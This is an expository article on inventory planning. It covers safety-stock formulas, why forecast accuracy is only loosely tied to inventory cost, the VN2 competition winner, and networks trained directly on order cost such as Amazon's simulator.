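$\hat D_L$ is the forecast of total demand over the lead time $L$, which here includes the delivery time and the wait until the next review. The safety stock is $z\,\sigma_L$, where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of past errors in forecasting these totals and $z$ depends on the service level the company wants.

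Suppose a shop reviews its stock of jam every week and deliveries take two weeks, so each order has to cover three weeks. The forecast is 40 jars a week, or 120 in total, and past forecasts of three-week totals had errors with a standard deviation of 25. For a 95% service level, $z$ is 1.645 and the safety stock is 41 jars, which makes the target 161. If the shop has 70 jars on the shelf and 40 on the way, it orders 51.

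A 99% service level would need a safety stock of 58 jars. The service level in this formula is the probability of not running out, while the fill rate is the share of demand that the shop meets from stock. A shop that runs out one week in ten, but is only one jar short each time, has a service level of 90% and a fill rate above 99%.

The standard deviation of the error in a three-week total depends on the weekly standard deviations and on how the weekly errors are correlated. If each week's error has a standard deviation of 12 jars and the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the total is 21 jars. If the errors of any two weeks have a correlation of 0.5, it is 29 jars, and the shop needs 41% more safety stock. Such correlation is common because a forecast that starts too low often stays too low for several weeks.

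This is a practical problem with some foundation models. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove that separate distributions for each future day can't determine the distribution of the total, because they are consistent with infinitely many patterns of correlation between days. DeepAR avoids the problem by simulating complete paths, but two-thirds of the foundation models in the paper's survey produce only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each step. TimesFM-3's quantiles also stop at the 90th percentile, so a shop that wants a 95% service level would have to extrapolate beyond them, which is unreliable. A simple way round both problems is to add up the point forecasts and measure past errors on the totals, as in the jam example.

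### Pack sizes

Shops often can't order the exact quantity that the formula gives. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, examined 929 products at a European retailer and found that the shops could order only 18% of them as single units. The most common pack contained 12 units, and the largest contained 100.

Kolassa, who works at the software company SAP, writes that better retail forecasts usually have surprisingly little effect on stock, because different forecasts often lead to the same order. Suppose a shop will sell 3 units of a product in a week. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but if the product comes in packs of 8 and the shelf is empty, both lead to an order for one pack. If the shop has 6 units left, neither leads to an order.

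However, the two forecasts in this example lead to different orders when the shop has 4 or 5 units left, because the forecast of 6 then triggers an order for a whole pack and the forecast of 4 doesn't. If every stock level from 0 to 7 is equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time, so the average order differs by 2 units, the same as the difference between the forecasts. A forecast that is consistently too high will therefore still raise the average stock. Pack sizes probably do more to reduce the effect of small random errors, because the shop already holds several surplus units of most products.

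Kolassa also disputes the evidence behind the M5 organisers' claim that small gains in accuracy reduce stock considerably. One of the studies they cited covered the monthly sales of a whole pharmaceutical company, and another covered aircraft parts, which are expensive and don't come in packs of eight. Better forecasts matter more during promotions, when sales can be many times the pack size. Walmart relies little on promotions, so simulations on M5 data may understate the value of good forecasts to a retailer that runs them often.

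### Eleven methods on M3's industrial series

Petropoulos and colleagues used the 334 monthly M3 series on industry, of which 256 record sales, shipments or production. They compared eleven statistical methods but no neural networks or tree-based models. Starting with 36 months of history, they forecast the next 12 months, placed an order, moved forward one month and repeated the process at least 60 times for each series.

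The simulated companies used the order-up-to policy with lead times of up to 12 months and target service levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. Suppliers had unlimited capacity, and customers waited if a product was out of stock. The researchers had no real costs, so they combined holding cost $C$, the variance of orders $v$ and the achieved service level $s$ into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\left[\left(\frac{C}{\bar C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{v}{\bar v}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\bar s}{s}\right)^2\right]}.$$

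A bar marks the average over all methods, and lower scores are better. The last two columns of the table explain some of the differences. They are for a lead time of 12 months and are given as multiples of the variance of monthly demand.

| Method | MASE | Inventory score | Variance of 12-month error | Variance of monthly changes in the 12-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPA | 0.832 | 0.930 | 72 | 11 |
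| Theta | 0.862 | 0.952 | 94 | 29 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 0.827 | 0.962 | 87 | 25 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.865 | 0.976 | 81 | 23 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 0.884 | 0.980 | 100 | 33 |
| Damped trend | 0.883 | 0.986 | 97 | 33 |
| ETS | 0.851 | 0.991 | 97 | 29 |
| ARIMA | 0.880 | 1.004 | 84 | 22 |
| Holt (trend) | 0.961 | 1.134 | 153 | 59 |
| Holt-Winters (trend and season) | 0.960 | 1.183 | 136 | 48 |
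| Naive | 0.945 | 1.819 | 109 | 88 |

MAPA, the best method, sums the monthly data into longer periods of two months to a year, fits exponential smoothing to each version and combines the results. It was statistically significantly better than every other method. The naive forecast, Holt and Holt-Winters were significantly worse than the rest, and the seven methods in between did not differ significantly from one another.

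On these data, a company could use MASE to rule out poor methods but not to choose among good ones. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between MASE and the inventory score is 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this correlation comes from the three methods that did badly on both measures. Among the other eight, it is only 0.52, which could easily be chance with so few methods.

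One reason for the differences is that MASE scores each month separately, and M5's score does the same for each day, so neither measures how errors build up over the lead time. ETS, for example, was slightly more accurate than simple exponential smoothing by MASE, but the variance of its error on 12-month totals was 20% higher.

The other reason is that some forecasts change a lot from month to month. With a constant safety stock, each order equals the month's demand plus the change in the forecast of demand over the lead time. Suppose the lead time is 12 months and demand rises from 100 a month to 110. The naive forecast for the next 12 months rises from 1,200 to 1,320, so the company orders 110 + 120 = 230 units. Exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the forecast only to 1,224, so the order is 134. A small change in demand can thus become a large change in the orders the supplier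 receives, which is called the bullwhip effect.

Order variance matters more to a factory that has to hire workers and run overtime to meet uneven orders than to a shop that buys a few boxes from a large wholesaler. Petropoulos and colleagues gave it the same weight as holding cost and service level, though the ranking changed little when they varied the weights between 20% and 50%. On holding cost and service level alone, MAPA was among the best methods at short lead times, while ARIMA and its average with ETS did well at longer ones. Most of the other methods were about equally good.

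Achieved service levels were below the targets at every lead time. The researchers attribute this to skewed forecast errors, since the safety-stock formula assumes a normal distribution. But the average skewness they report is at most 0.13 in absolute value, which on its own would lower the service level by well under one percentage point. Some series may have been much more skewed than the average. The formula also assumes that future errors will be as large as past ones, so safety stock will be too low whenever demand becomes less predictable.

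### When accuracy matters less

Theodorou and colleagues used popular methods to produce quantile forecasts for the M5 retail products, then simulated holding, ordering and lost-sales costs under several versions of the order-up-to policy. Accuracy mattered more when holding costs were similar to or higher than lost-sales costs. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not necessarily the best one for the company, especially for products with intermittent demand and for short review periods and lead times.

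These conditions describe a large part of a supermarket's range. A tin of soup costs very little to keep for another day, while running out loses the shop the profit on a sale and perhaps the customer. Fresh bread is different because the shop throws away what it doesn't sell. If a loaf costs €2 to buy and sells for €3, the shop loses €2 on each unsold loaf and misses €1 of profit on each loaf it is short. Under the newsvendor rule, it should therefore stock enough to meet all demand on only one day in three.

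One probable reason for the finding is that when lost sales are expensive, the best order is a high quantile of demand. If a missed sale costs 19 times as much as a surplus unit, the shop should stock enough to meet demand 95% of the time. The right order then depends on how high demand can go, which average accuracy barely reflects.

For slow-moving products, even large differences between forecasts may also have no effect on how much stock a shop needs. Suppose daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent customers, and the shop wants enough stock to meet demand on 95% of days. It needs 2 units for any average demand between 0.36 and 0.81 units a day, so one forecast can be more than twice as high as another and lead to the same order. Over a longer lead time, total demand is larger and the two forecasts would usually lead to different orders.

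A simulation of truck parts found almost no link between accuracy and cost. Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, generated three years of mostly intermittent demand in 48 scenarios, with different numbers of trucks and different lifetimes for the parts. They trained seven methods on the first two years and simulated a year of holding, ordering, transport, rush-order and shortage costs:

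| Method | MAE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Croston | 0.52 | 740,000 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 750,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 750,000 |
| SBA | 0.51 | 780,000 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 780,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 840,000 |

XGBoost and the random forest had the same MAE, but XGBoost led to 9% higher costs. Within a scenario, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE, so methods with lower errors had, if anything, slightly higher costs.

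Fukuhara and colleagues tuned every method to minimise MAE, which favours low forecasts when demand is intermittent. SBA, which reduces Croston's forecasts by a few percent, had a slightly lower MAE than Croston's method but a 5% higher cost. This suggests that forecasts closer to zero caused costly shortages, but the researchers don't report bias, so their results can't confirm it. The data were also artificial, and all the parts had the same price and delivery time.

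### Better forecasts or a better policy

If forecast accuracy is only loosely related to cost, a company may save more by improving its ordering policy. In *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) ran a simulation on M5 data and found that more accurate forecasts generally reduced inventory costs, but that optimising the policy could save even more.

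The Easter buns show how this can happen, since the right quantile saved 37% and the better forecast only 10%. The review period is another part of the policy. If deliveries take a week, each order has to cover three weeks of demand when a shop reviews its stock every two weeks, but only two when it reviews weekly. If forecast errors are independent from week to week, switching to weekly reviews reduces the safety stock by 18%, nearly twice as much as a 10% reduction in forecast error would. The shop then has to place and unpack twice as many orders, so the change saves money only if ordering costs little.

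The best replenishment settings differ between products, and simulating every combination for thousands of products takes a lot of computing. In *Optimizing inventory control through a data-driven and model-independent framework*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2023) therefore trained tree-based models to estimate a product's inventory results from its demand pattern and replenishment settings. A company can use such machine learning models to choose a policy and still forecast with a simple method.

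By contrast, *A data-driven newsvendor problem* (2019) tested ordering methods on till data from a large German bakery chain and found that machine learning did substantially better than traditional methods if the dataset was large enough. Better forecasts brought more benefit than the other possible advantages of data-driven ordering.

The two findings are compatible. Baked goods lose most of their value overnight, so a bakery has less reason to hold a large surplus, and accuracy should matter more. The bakery study also compared only ways of using data to solve the newsvendor problem, whereas optimising a policy can include changing the review period or replacing a rule that ignores costs. A company probably has more to gain from better forecasts once its policy is well chosen, and until then from fixing the policy.

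### Neural networks on M5 food sales

A direct argument for neural networks comes from Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They forecast daily sales one day ahead for one food department in California, using the last 28 days of their M5 data as the test period. Each surplus unit cost 1 and each missing unit cost 5, as with the Easter buns. Their two neural networks, an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (temporal CNN), reduced the cost by 18.1% and 18.7% compared with a naive forecast:

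| Method | MAE | Average daily cost | Fill rate | Implied bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.505 | 4.521 | 53.4% | 0.00 |
| ARIMA | 1.486 | 4.258 | 57.2% | 0.10 |
| Holt-Winters | 1.487 | 4.182 | 58.3% | 0.14 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.293 | 3.854 | 60.5% | 0.01 |
| XGBoost | 1.289 | 3.839 | 60.6% | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 1.243 | 3.704 | 62.0% | 0.01 |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 3.674 | 63.2% | 0.10 |

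The naive forecast is a weak baseline because it ignores the weekly cycle. The two networks reduced the cost by 11% and 12% compared with Holt-Winters, and by about 4% compared with XGBoost, which, like the networks, was trained on all the products together.

The low fill rates are a more serious problem. Even the best method met only 63% of demand, which no supermarket would accept. Fill rates were this low because Marik and colleagues set each order equal to the point forecast. A missing unit cost five times as much as a surplus one, so the newsvendor rule would have set orders high enough to cover demand on 83% of days.

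Under their ordering rule, two numbers determine the cost. The MAE is the average surplus plus the average shortage, and the bias is the surplus minus the shortage. The cost is the surplus plus five times the shortage, so

$$\text{cost} = 3 \times \text{MAE} - 2 \times \text{bias}.$$

The last column of the table follows from this formula. Gradient boosting and the temporal CNN had the same MAE, 1.293, but costs of 3.854 and 3.674. The difference is entirely due to bias, since the CNN's forecasts were about 0.09 units a day higher. Holt-Winters and ARIMA had almost identical errors, but Holt-Winters had a lower cost for the same reason. When orders are too low, a forecast that is slightly too high saves money. Adding a small constant to the gradient-boosting forecasts might have saved as much as switching to the CNN.

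Bias also explains why the cheapest method changes with the shortage cost. When each missing unit cost 2, the more accurate LSTM was cheapest, at 1.858 compared with 1.888 for the CNN. When each missing unit cost 10, the CNN was cheapest, at 6.652 compared with 6.781 for the LSTM.

By the same formula, a lower MAE still accounts for about three-quarters of the CNN's saving over the naive forecast and nearly all of the LSTM's. The study is therefore evidence that more accurate forecasts can reduce costs under a fixed ordering rule.

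The ordering rule probably added more to costs than the choice of model did, however. Average demand in the test works out at about 1.6 units per product per day. If demand followed a Poisson distribution with a known average of 1.6, ordering 1.6 units would cost 3.10 a day and fill 68% of demand. The newsvendor rule would order 3 units, which would fill 93% of demand and cut the daily cost by a third, to 2.06, without any change in the forecast. Real sales vary more than this, so the exact figures would differ. The comparison between models might also change if each had to forecast a high quantile.

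The test covers one department over four weeks and treats every day as a separate newsvendor problem, although many foods keep for longer than a day. The paper also describes a network in which a distribution centre supplies several stores, but reports no cost or service figures for that network.

### Tuning a forecast on inventory results

Forecasters usually choose a method's parameters to minimise past forecast error and calculate orders afterwards. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, proposed choosing the parameters by their effect on inventory. For simple exponential smoothing, the procedure works as follows:

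1. The program picks a value for the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ and for the starting level.
2. It runs through past sales week by week, making forecasts and placing orders under the company's own policy.
3. It compares the achieved service level with the target and squares the difference.
4. It tries other values until it can't reduce the difference any further.

They tested this on 229 household and hygiene products from a British manufacturer, with 173 weeks of sales for each and lead times of three and five weeks. The last 52 weeks were the test period. For comparison, they fitted the same smoothing model in four ways that minimise squared error.

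Errors on lead-time totals were 3% to 16% higher than with the usual fit, depending on the lead time and service target. The paper's text gives a maximum increase of 9%, but its table includes the 16% figure. Bias was 25% to 62% lower. Achieved service levels were closer to the targets than with any of the other fits, and the company would have had fewer shortages with the same amount of stock.

For one product, the usual fit gave $\alpha = 0.033$ and the inventory simulation gave 0.356. The lower value averages out noise well but adapts slowly. If demand shifts permanently, the forecast moves only halfway to the new level in 20 weeks, and during that time every order is wrong in the same direction. With the higher value, it moves more than halfway in two weeks.

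The higher value also increases the safety stock, because the variance of the lead-time error grows with $\alpha$ in the formula that Kourentzes and colleagues used. Over three weeks, raising $\alpha$ from 0.033 to 0.356 increases the safety stock by 34% if the weekly error stays the same. The program can therefore correct a service level that is too low by making the forecast more reactive, even if the forecast was fine. A company could instead keep the accurate forecast and adjust each product's safety stock until the simulation reached the target. The study didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a different forecast.

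The procedure is also harder to run. With squared error, this smoothing model has a single best solution that software finds easily. With the inventory simulation, the search can stop at many parameter values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the researchers had to start it from many points. They also couldn't use the standard statistical criteria for choosing between models, because those assume that the parameters fit past demand as closely as possible.

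Forecasts tuned this way depend on the company's policy. If the manufacturer raises its service target from 95% to 99%, the program produces a different forecast of the same demand. A finance department that uses the forecasts to predict revenue would need a version tuned for accuracy.

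## The VN2 competition: forecasts judged by inventory cost

The M competitions ranked entries by forecast error, whereas the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge ranked them by what their orders would have cost a grocery retailer. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which forecast demand first and then applied a simple ordering rule. The entry's total cost was 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark. Amazon instead trained a neural network directly on the profit its orders bring. In a live trial, this reduced stock by about 12% with no measurable loss of revenue. Smaller experiments suggest that the choice between the two approaches depends largely on how well the company has estimated demand uncertainty.

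### Six orders for 599 products

The VN2 data cover 599 combinations of product and store, with three years of weekly sales up to April 2024. Average sales range from 0.3 to 99 units a week, and 43% of the weekly values are zero. The product was out of stock in 10.6% of weeks. Entrants knew which weeks these were but had no data on prices or promotions.

Once a week for six weeks, entrants submitted an order for every product in every store. Goods ordered at the end of one week went on sale two full weeks later. Each unit of unmet demand cost €1, and each unit left at the end of a week cost €0.20. Unsold goods never spoiled, and customers who found a product out of stock didn't come back for it later.

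The benchmark forecast demand with a seasonally weighted average of 13 weeks and ordered enough to cover four weeks. It cost €4,334, and Szabłowski's winning entry cost €3,763, or 13.2% less. No order could arrive before the third week, so the costs of the first two weeks were the same for everyone. If the totals include those weeks, the winner saved more than 13.2% of the costs that entrants could influence.

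Like M5, VN2 had a single short test period, so luck may have decided the order of the leading entries. Szabłowski's report can't show whether forecasting first was the better strategy in this contest, because it doesn't give the other entrants' methods or scores.

### The winning forecast

Szabłowski used CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, and trained it on all 599 series together:

1. The program treats sales in out-of-stock weeks as missing instead of zero. If a product sold 6, 0, 8 and 6 units and was out of stock in the second week, its average is 6.7 instead of 5. This doesn't correct weeks in which a product sold out on Friday, because the data mark only weeks without any sales as out of stock.
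2. From the remaining sales it calculates the inputs. They include the last four weeks' sales, sales at the same time last year, recent averages and trends, the share of weeks with sales, the week of the year, and labels for the product and store.
3. It puts products on a common scale, as DeepAR does, but divides sales by an estimate of the product's annual sales, 53 times its weekly average over the past year.
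4. The most recent year counts fully in training, the year before counts half and the year before that a quarter.
5. Three separate models forecast sales one, two and three weeks ahead.

Training minimised the squared error of scaled sales, which avoids the near-zero forecasts that minimising absolute error can produce when demand is sporadic. Szabłowski used absolute error to choose the model's settings, however, and measured it in units so that products with higher sales had more influence.

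The calendar inputs account for about 60% of the measured importance in the three-week model, and the latest week's sales for only 0.3%. However, Szabłowski measured importance on the training data, where each week of the year occurs about three times, so the trees may have partly memorised what happened in those weeks.

Szabłowski also tried LightGBM and a random forest with the same inputs, and attributes much of the performance to those inputs. The product and store labels improved the competition score, but Szabłowski advises against relying on them in practice because they are useless for new products. LightGBM had the same problem with products left out of training in the M5 data.

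### The ordering rule

With these costs, the newsvendor rule says to cover demand 83% of the time, as with the Easter buns. Szabłowski's rule works out how much stock will be left when the new order arrives and tops it up to the target

$$B = \hat D_3 + 0.967\,k\,\sqrt{\hat D_3},$$

where $\hat D_3$ is the forecast for the third week. The number 0.967 comes from the 83% target and a normal distribution, and $k$ sets the size of the safety stock.

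Suppose a shop has 4 packs of coffee left, expects deliveries of 5 and 12 packs at the start of the next two weeks, and forecasts demand of 10, 8 and 9 packs. In the first week it has 9 packs and should sell them all. In the second it has 12 and should sell 8, which leaves 4. With $k = 1$, the target for the third week is 9 + 0.967 × 3 = 11.9 packs, so the shop orders 8.

Szabłowski chose a single value of $k$ for all products by simulating orders in a validation period and taking the value with the lowest total cost. The trees, by contrast, were trained on forecast error.

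The rule's safety stock depends only on the forecast for the third week, although errors in the first two weeks also affect how much stock is left. The value of $k$ can make up for this on average, but not for each product.

It also rounds forecasts to whole units before calculating the safety stock. A forecast of 0.4 units a week becomes 0, so the safety stock is also 0 and the shop never orders the product. If weekly demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.4, stocking nothing costs an average of €0.40 a week in missed sales, while starting each week with one unit would cost about €0.20. Leaving such forecasts unrounded might have reduced the winner's costs on its slowest products.

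### Forecast or ordering rule?

The results don't show how much of the 13.2% saving came from the forecasts and how much from the ordering rule, because the winner and the benchmark differed in both. Szabłowski writes that forecast accuracy drives the ordering rule's performance, but also that accounting for lead time and unequal costs can matter more than using a more complex model. Simulating the winner's rule with the benchmark's forecasts, and the benchmark's rule with the winner's forecasts, would test these claims.

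The ordering rule probably contributed something. With weekly orders and a two-week lead time, the stock on hand and on order must cover three weeks. If the benchmark's four weeks include stock on order, its safety stock was one week's demand for every product. A product that sells 64 times as much as another would then have 64 times the safety stock, compared with only eight times under the winner's rule. The winner's ratio is closer to how random variation grows when customers arrive independently, so the benchmark probably held too much stock of big sellers, too little of slow ones, or both.

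### Training a network on the cost of its orders

The alternative is to train the whole model on cost. In *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem*, Oroojlooyjadid, Snyder and Takáč (2016) built a neural network that maps the weekday, month and department to an order quantity, and trained it to minimise the newsvendor cost of that order. For a one-off order, this is equivalent to training a quantile forecast at the right quantile, because the newsvendor cost is proportional to the pinball loss.

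They tested the network on 13,170 sales records from 24 departments of a retailer, with 100 combinations of costs. The closest rivals were two machine-learning methods, nearest neighbours and a random forest, whose costs were 15% and 16% higher on average. The two-step method cost about a quarter more. (The paper lists five figures for four methods, so its exact result is either 23% or 26%.)

This comparison favours the network in two ways. The two-step method calculated a separate mean and standard deviation for each combination of weekday, month and department, often from only a handful of records, and assumed a normal distribution. The network pooled all the records, so its lead may come from pooling rather than training on cost. The researchers also write that they used test-set results to choose among 100 candidate networks, which makes the chosen network look better than it would on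 new data.

The methods differed much less on generated data. When all records came from a single distribution, they gave nearly the same results. With 200 groups of products and days, the two-step method was the best if demand really was normal and among the worst if it was uniform.

Direct training differs more from other methods when the best decision isn't a single quantile. In another test, the network chose both the stock level at which to reorder and how much to order. On the retail data, its decisions cost 3.5% less than those of a standard method that assumed normally distributed demand.

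### A wrong forecast that gives the right order

The Easter buns show how direct training can help when a model's assumptions are wrong. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, but suppose the bakery's software assumes a standard deviation of 40 and can adjust only the mean. With the two-step method, the software estimates the mean correctly and orders far too many buns. If it instead chooses the mean that leads to the lowest cost, it settles on 81, because this offsets the excessive safety stock:

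| | Forecast mean | Order if a missing bun costs 5 | Order if a missing bun costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, wrong standard deviation | 100 | 139 | 117 |
| Trained on a shortage cost of 5, wrong standard deviation | 81 | 119 | 98 |
| Correct distribution | 100 | 119 | 109 |

At a shortage cost of 5, direct training reduces the expected cost from about 40 to 30, the lowest possible. But the resulting forecast, like the smoothing forecasts tuned on inventory results, suits only the costs used in training. When the shortage cost falls to 2, the order based on that forecast is too low until someone retrains the model, whereas the correct distribution gives the right order at both costs.

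A model covering many products can't always offset its errors this neatly. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compared three methods in a simulation with five products and one adjustable number. The first method fitted the demand model and then optimised the orders, the second fitted the same model to minimise cost, and the third used no demand model and chose the orders that would have cost least in the past. The first method was best when the model was nearly correct. As the model's assumed spread of demand moved further from the truth, the ranking gradually reversed, and more data no longer helped the two methods that relied on the model.

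Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. Direct training has the advantage when the model is wrong, but the two-step method can do better when the model is nearly right. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that calculating the cost of a decision discards much of the information in the data, which makes learning less efficient if the model is correct.

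For example, if the bakery orders the same number of buns every year, the order that minimises past costs is the 83% quantile of past demand. This quantile depends on how many past values lie above it, but not on how far above it they are. Fitting a normal distribution uses the size of every value. If demand is normal, the bakery needs about 50% more data to estimate the order as precisely from the quantile as from the fitted distribution.

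### Amazon's simulator

Real replenishment involves a long sequence of orders, and each one affects how much stock is left for later weeks. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a network for this problem at Amazon by replaying history:

1. The program takes past demand, prices and costs as given, on the assumption that Amazon's orders didn't influence them. For periods without stock, it estimates demand from page views. If 5% of views normally lead to a sale and customers viewed an unavailable product 100 times, it adds 5 units.
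2. Each week, the network receives the current stock, goods on order, past demand, holidays, price and cost, and returns an order quantity.
3. The program simulates deliveries and sales, then adds up revenue minus purchasing costs.
4. It calculates how a small change in each order would have changed total profit, and adjusts the network's weights accordingly.

The researchers used 80,000 products, with 104 weeks for training and the last 19 weeks of the data for testing. The table gives profit as a percentage of what perfect knowledge of the future would have earned, for three levels of starting stock:

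| Policy | No starting stock | Amazon's actual stock | Stock left by the newsvendor policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | 29.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Adjusted newsvendor | 47.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Network trained on profit | 58.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

In the last column, the network's profit was 21% higher than the newsvendor policy's, though the paper's text gives 23%. But the adjusted newsvendor policy achieved 64% of this improvement, and the network's profit was 7% higher than the adjusted policy's. Standard order-up-to policies assume that customers wait when a product is out of stock, so they order for demand that the retailer has lost. To correct for this, the adjusted policy simply divides the newsvendor target by the product's average lead time and multiplies the result by 2.5, the median lead time.

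The simulation also left out some practical problems. It assumed that suppliers always delivered the full order, set no limits on order quantities, and used forecast lead times instead of actual ones.

The live trial is stronger evidence. Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the network or Amazon's existing newsvendor system for 26 weeks. The network's products had 12% less stock, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. The difference in revenue was not statistically significant, though this doesn't rule out a small loss of sales. The trial didn't include the adjusted newsvendor policy, so it can't show how much of the reduction Amazon could have achieved without a network.

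JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, has used another form of direct training. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict the orders that would have been best in hindsight. Madeka and colleagues object that this leaves out the effect of uncertainty on the best order. For example, a shop that knows future demand doesn't need safety stock.

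### How close simple rules can come

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) applied Amazon's training method to textbook problems with simulated demand. For products that spoil after two periods, the network earned 23% more profit than a standard order-up-to policy. But it earned 0.7% less than the same kind of policy with the best possible target level, so setting that level well could achieve a similar gain without the network.

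In a harder problem, a shop could order from a fast, expensive supplier or a slow, cheap one. The network's profit was 0.35% lower than a classical rule's when the slow supplier took four periods to deliver, and 1.7% higher when it took nine. The rules had an advantage in these tests because they used the true distribution of demand, while the network received only past demand. A company would have to estimate that distribution, which could make the rules perform worse.

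Maggiar and colleagues also compared the two approaches on grocery sales from Favorita, where demand jumps at Christmas and also jumped after a 2016 earthquake. They report that the network trained on profit outperformed the two-step method. This fits the theory, since a two-step method is more likely to start from wrong assumptions when demand changes abruptly.

### Checking the orders and changing the costs

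One reason Szabłowski gives for separating the forecast from the order decision is that the forecast is then easier to check. If a shop runs out of coffee, the manager can compare the forecast with actual demand and see whether the forecast or the safety stock was too low. A network that returns only an order quantity doesn't allow this comparison.

In rare situations, Maggiar and colleagues' networks ordered more when the shop already had more stock, which would make them hard for managers to trust. The researchers penalized such orders during training, which made the orders more consistent and changed average profit by less than 0.3%.

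Changing costs are a problem for only some directly trained models. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues retuned their network for each combination of costs, which took about 12 hours, compared with 10 seconds for the two-step method. Amazon's network takes each product's price and cost as inputs, so it can adapt to changes similar to those in its training data. A new kind of constraint, such as a limit on warehouse space, would still require changes to the simulator and more training.

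According to *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026), direct training also tends to require more complex optimisation and custom models, which can make it hard to use on a large scale. Amazon can spread the expense of that work over a vast number of products. A smaller retailer could start by keeping its existing forecasts and using simulated cost to choose its safety stock, as Szabłowski did with $k$. If costs change, it can choose the safety stock again without retraining the forecasting model.
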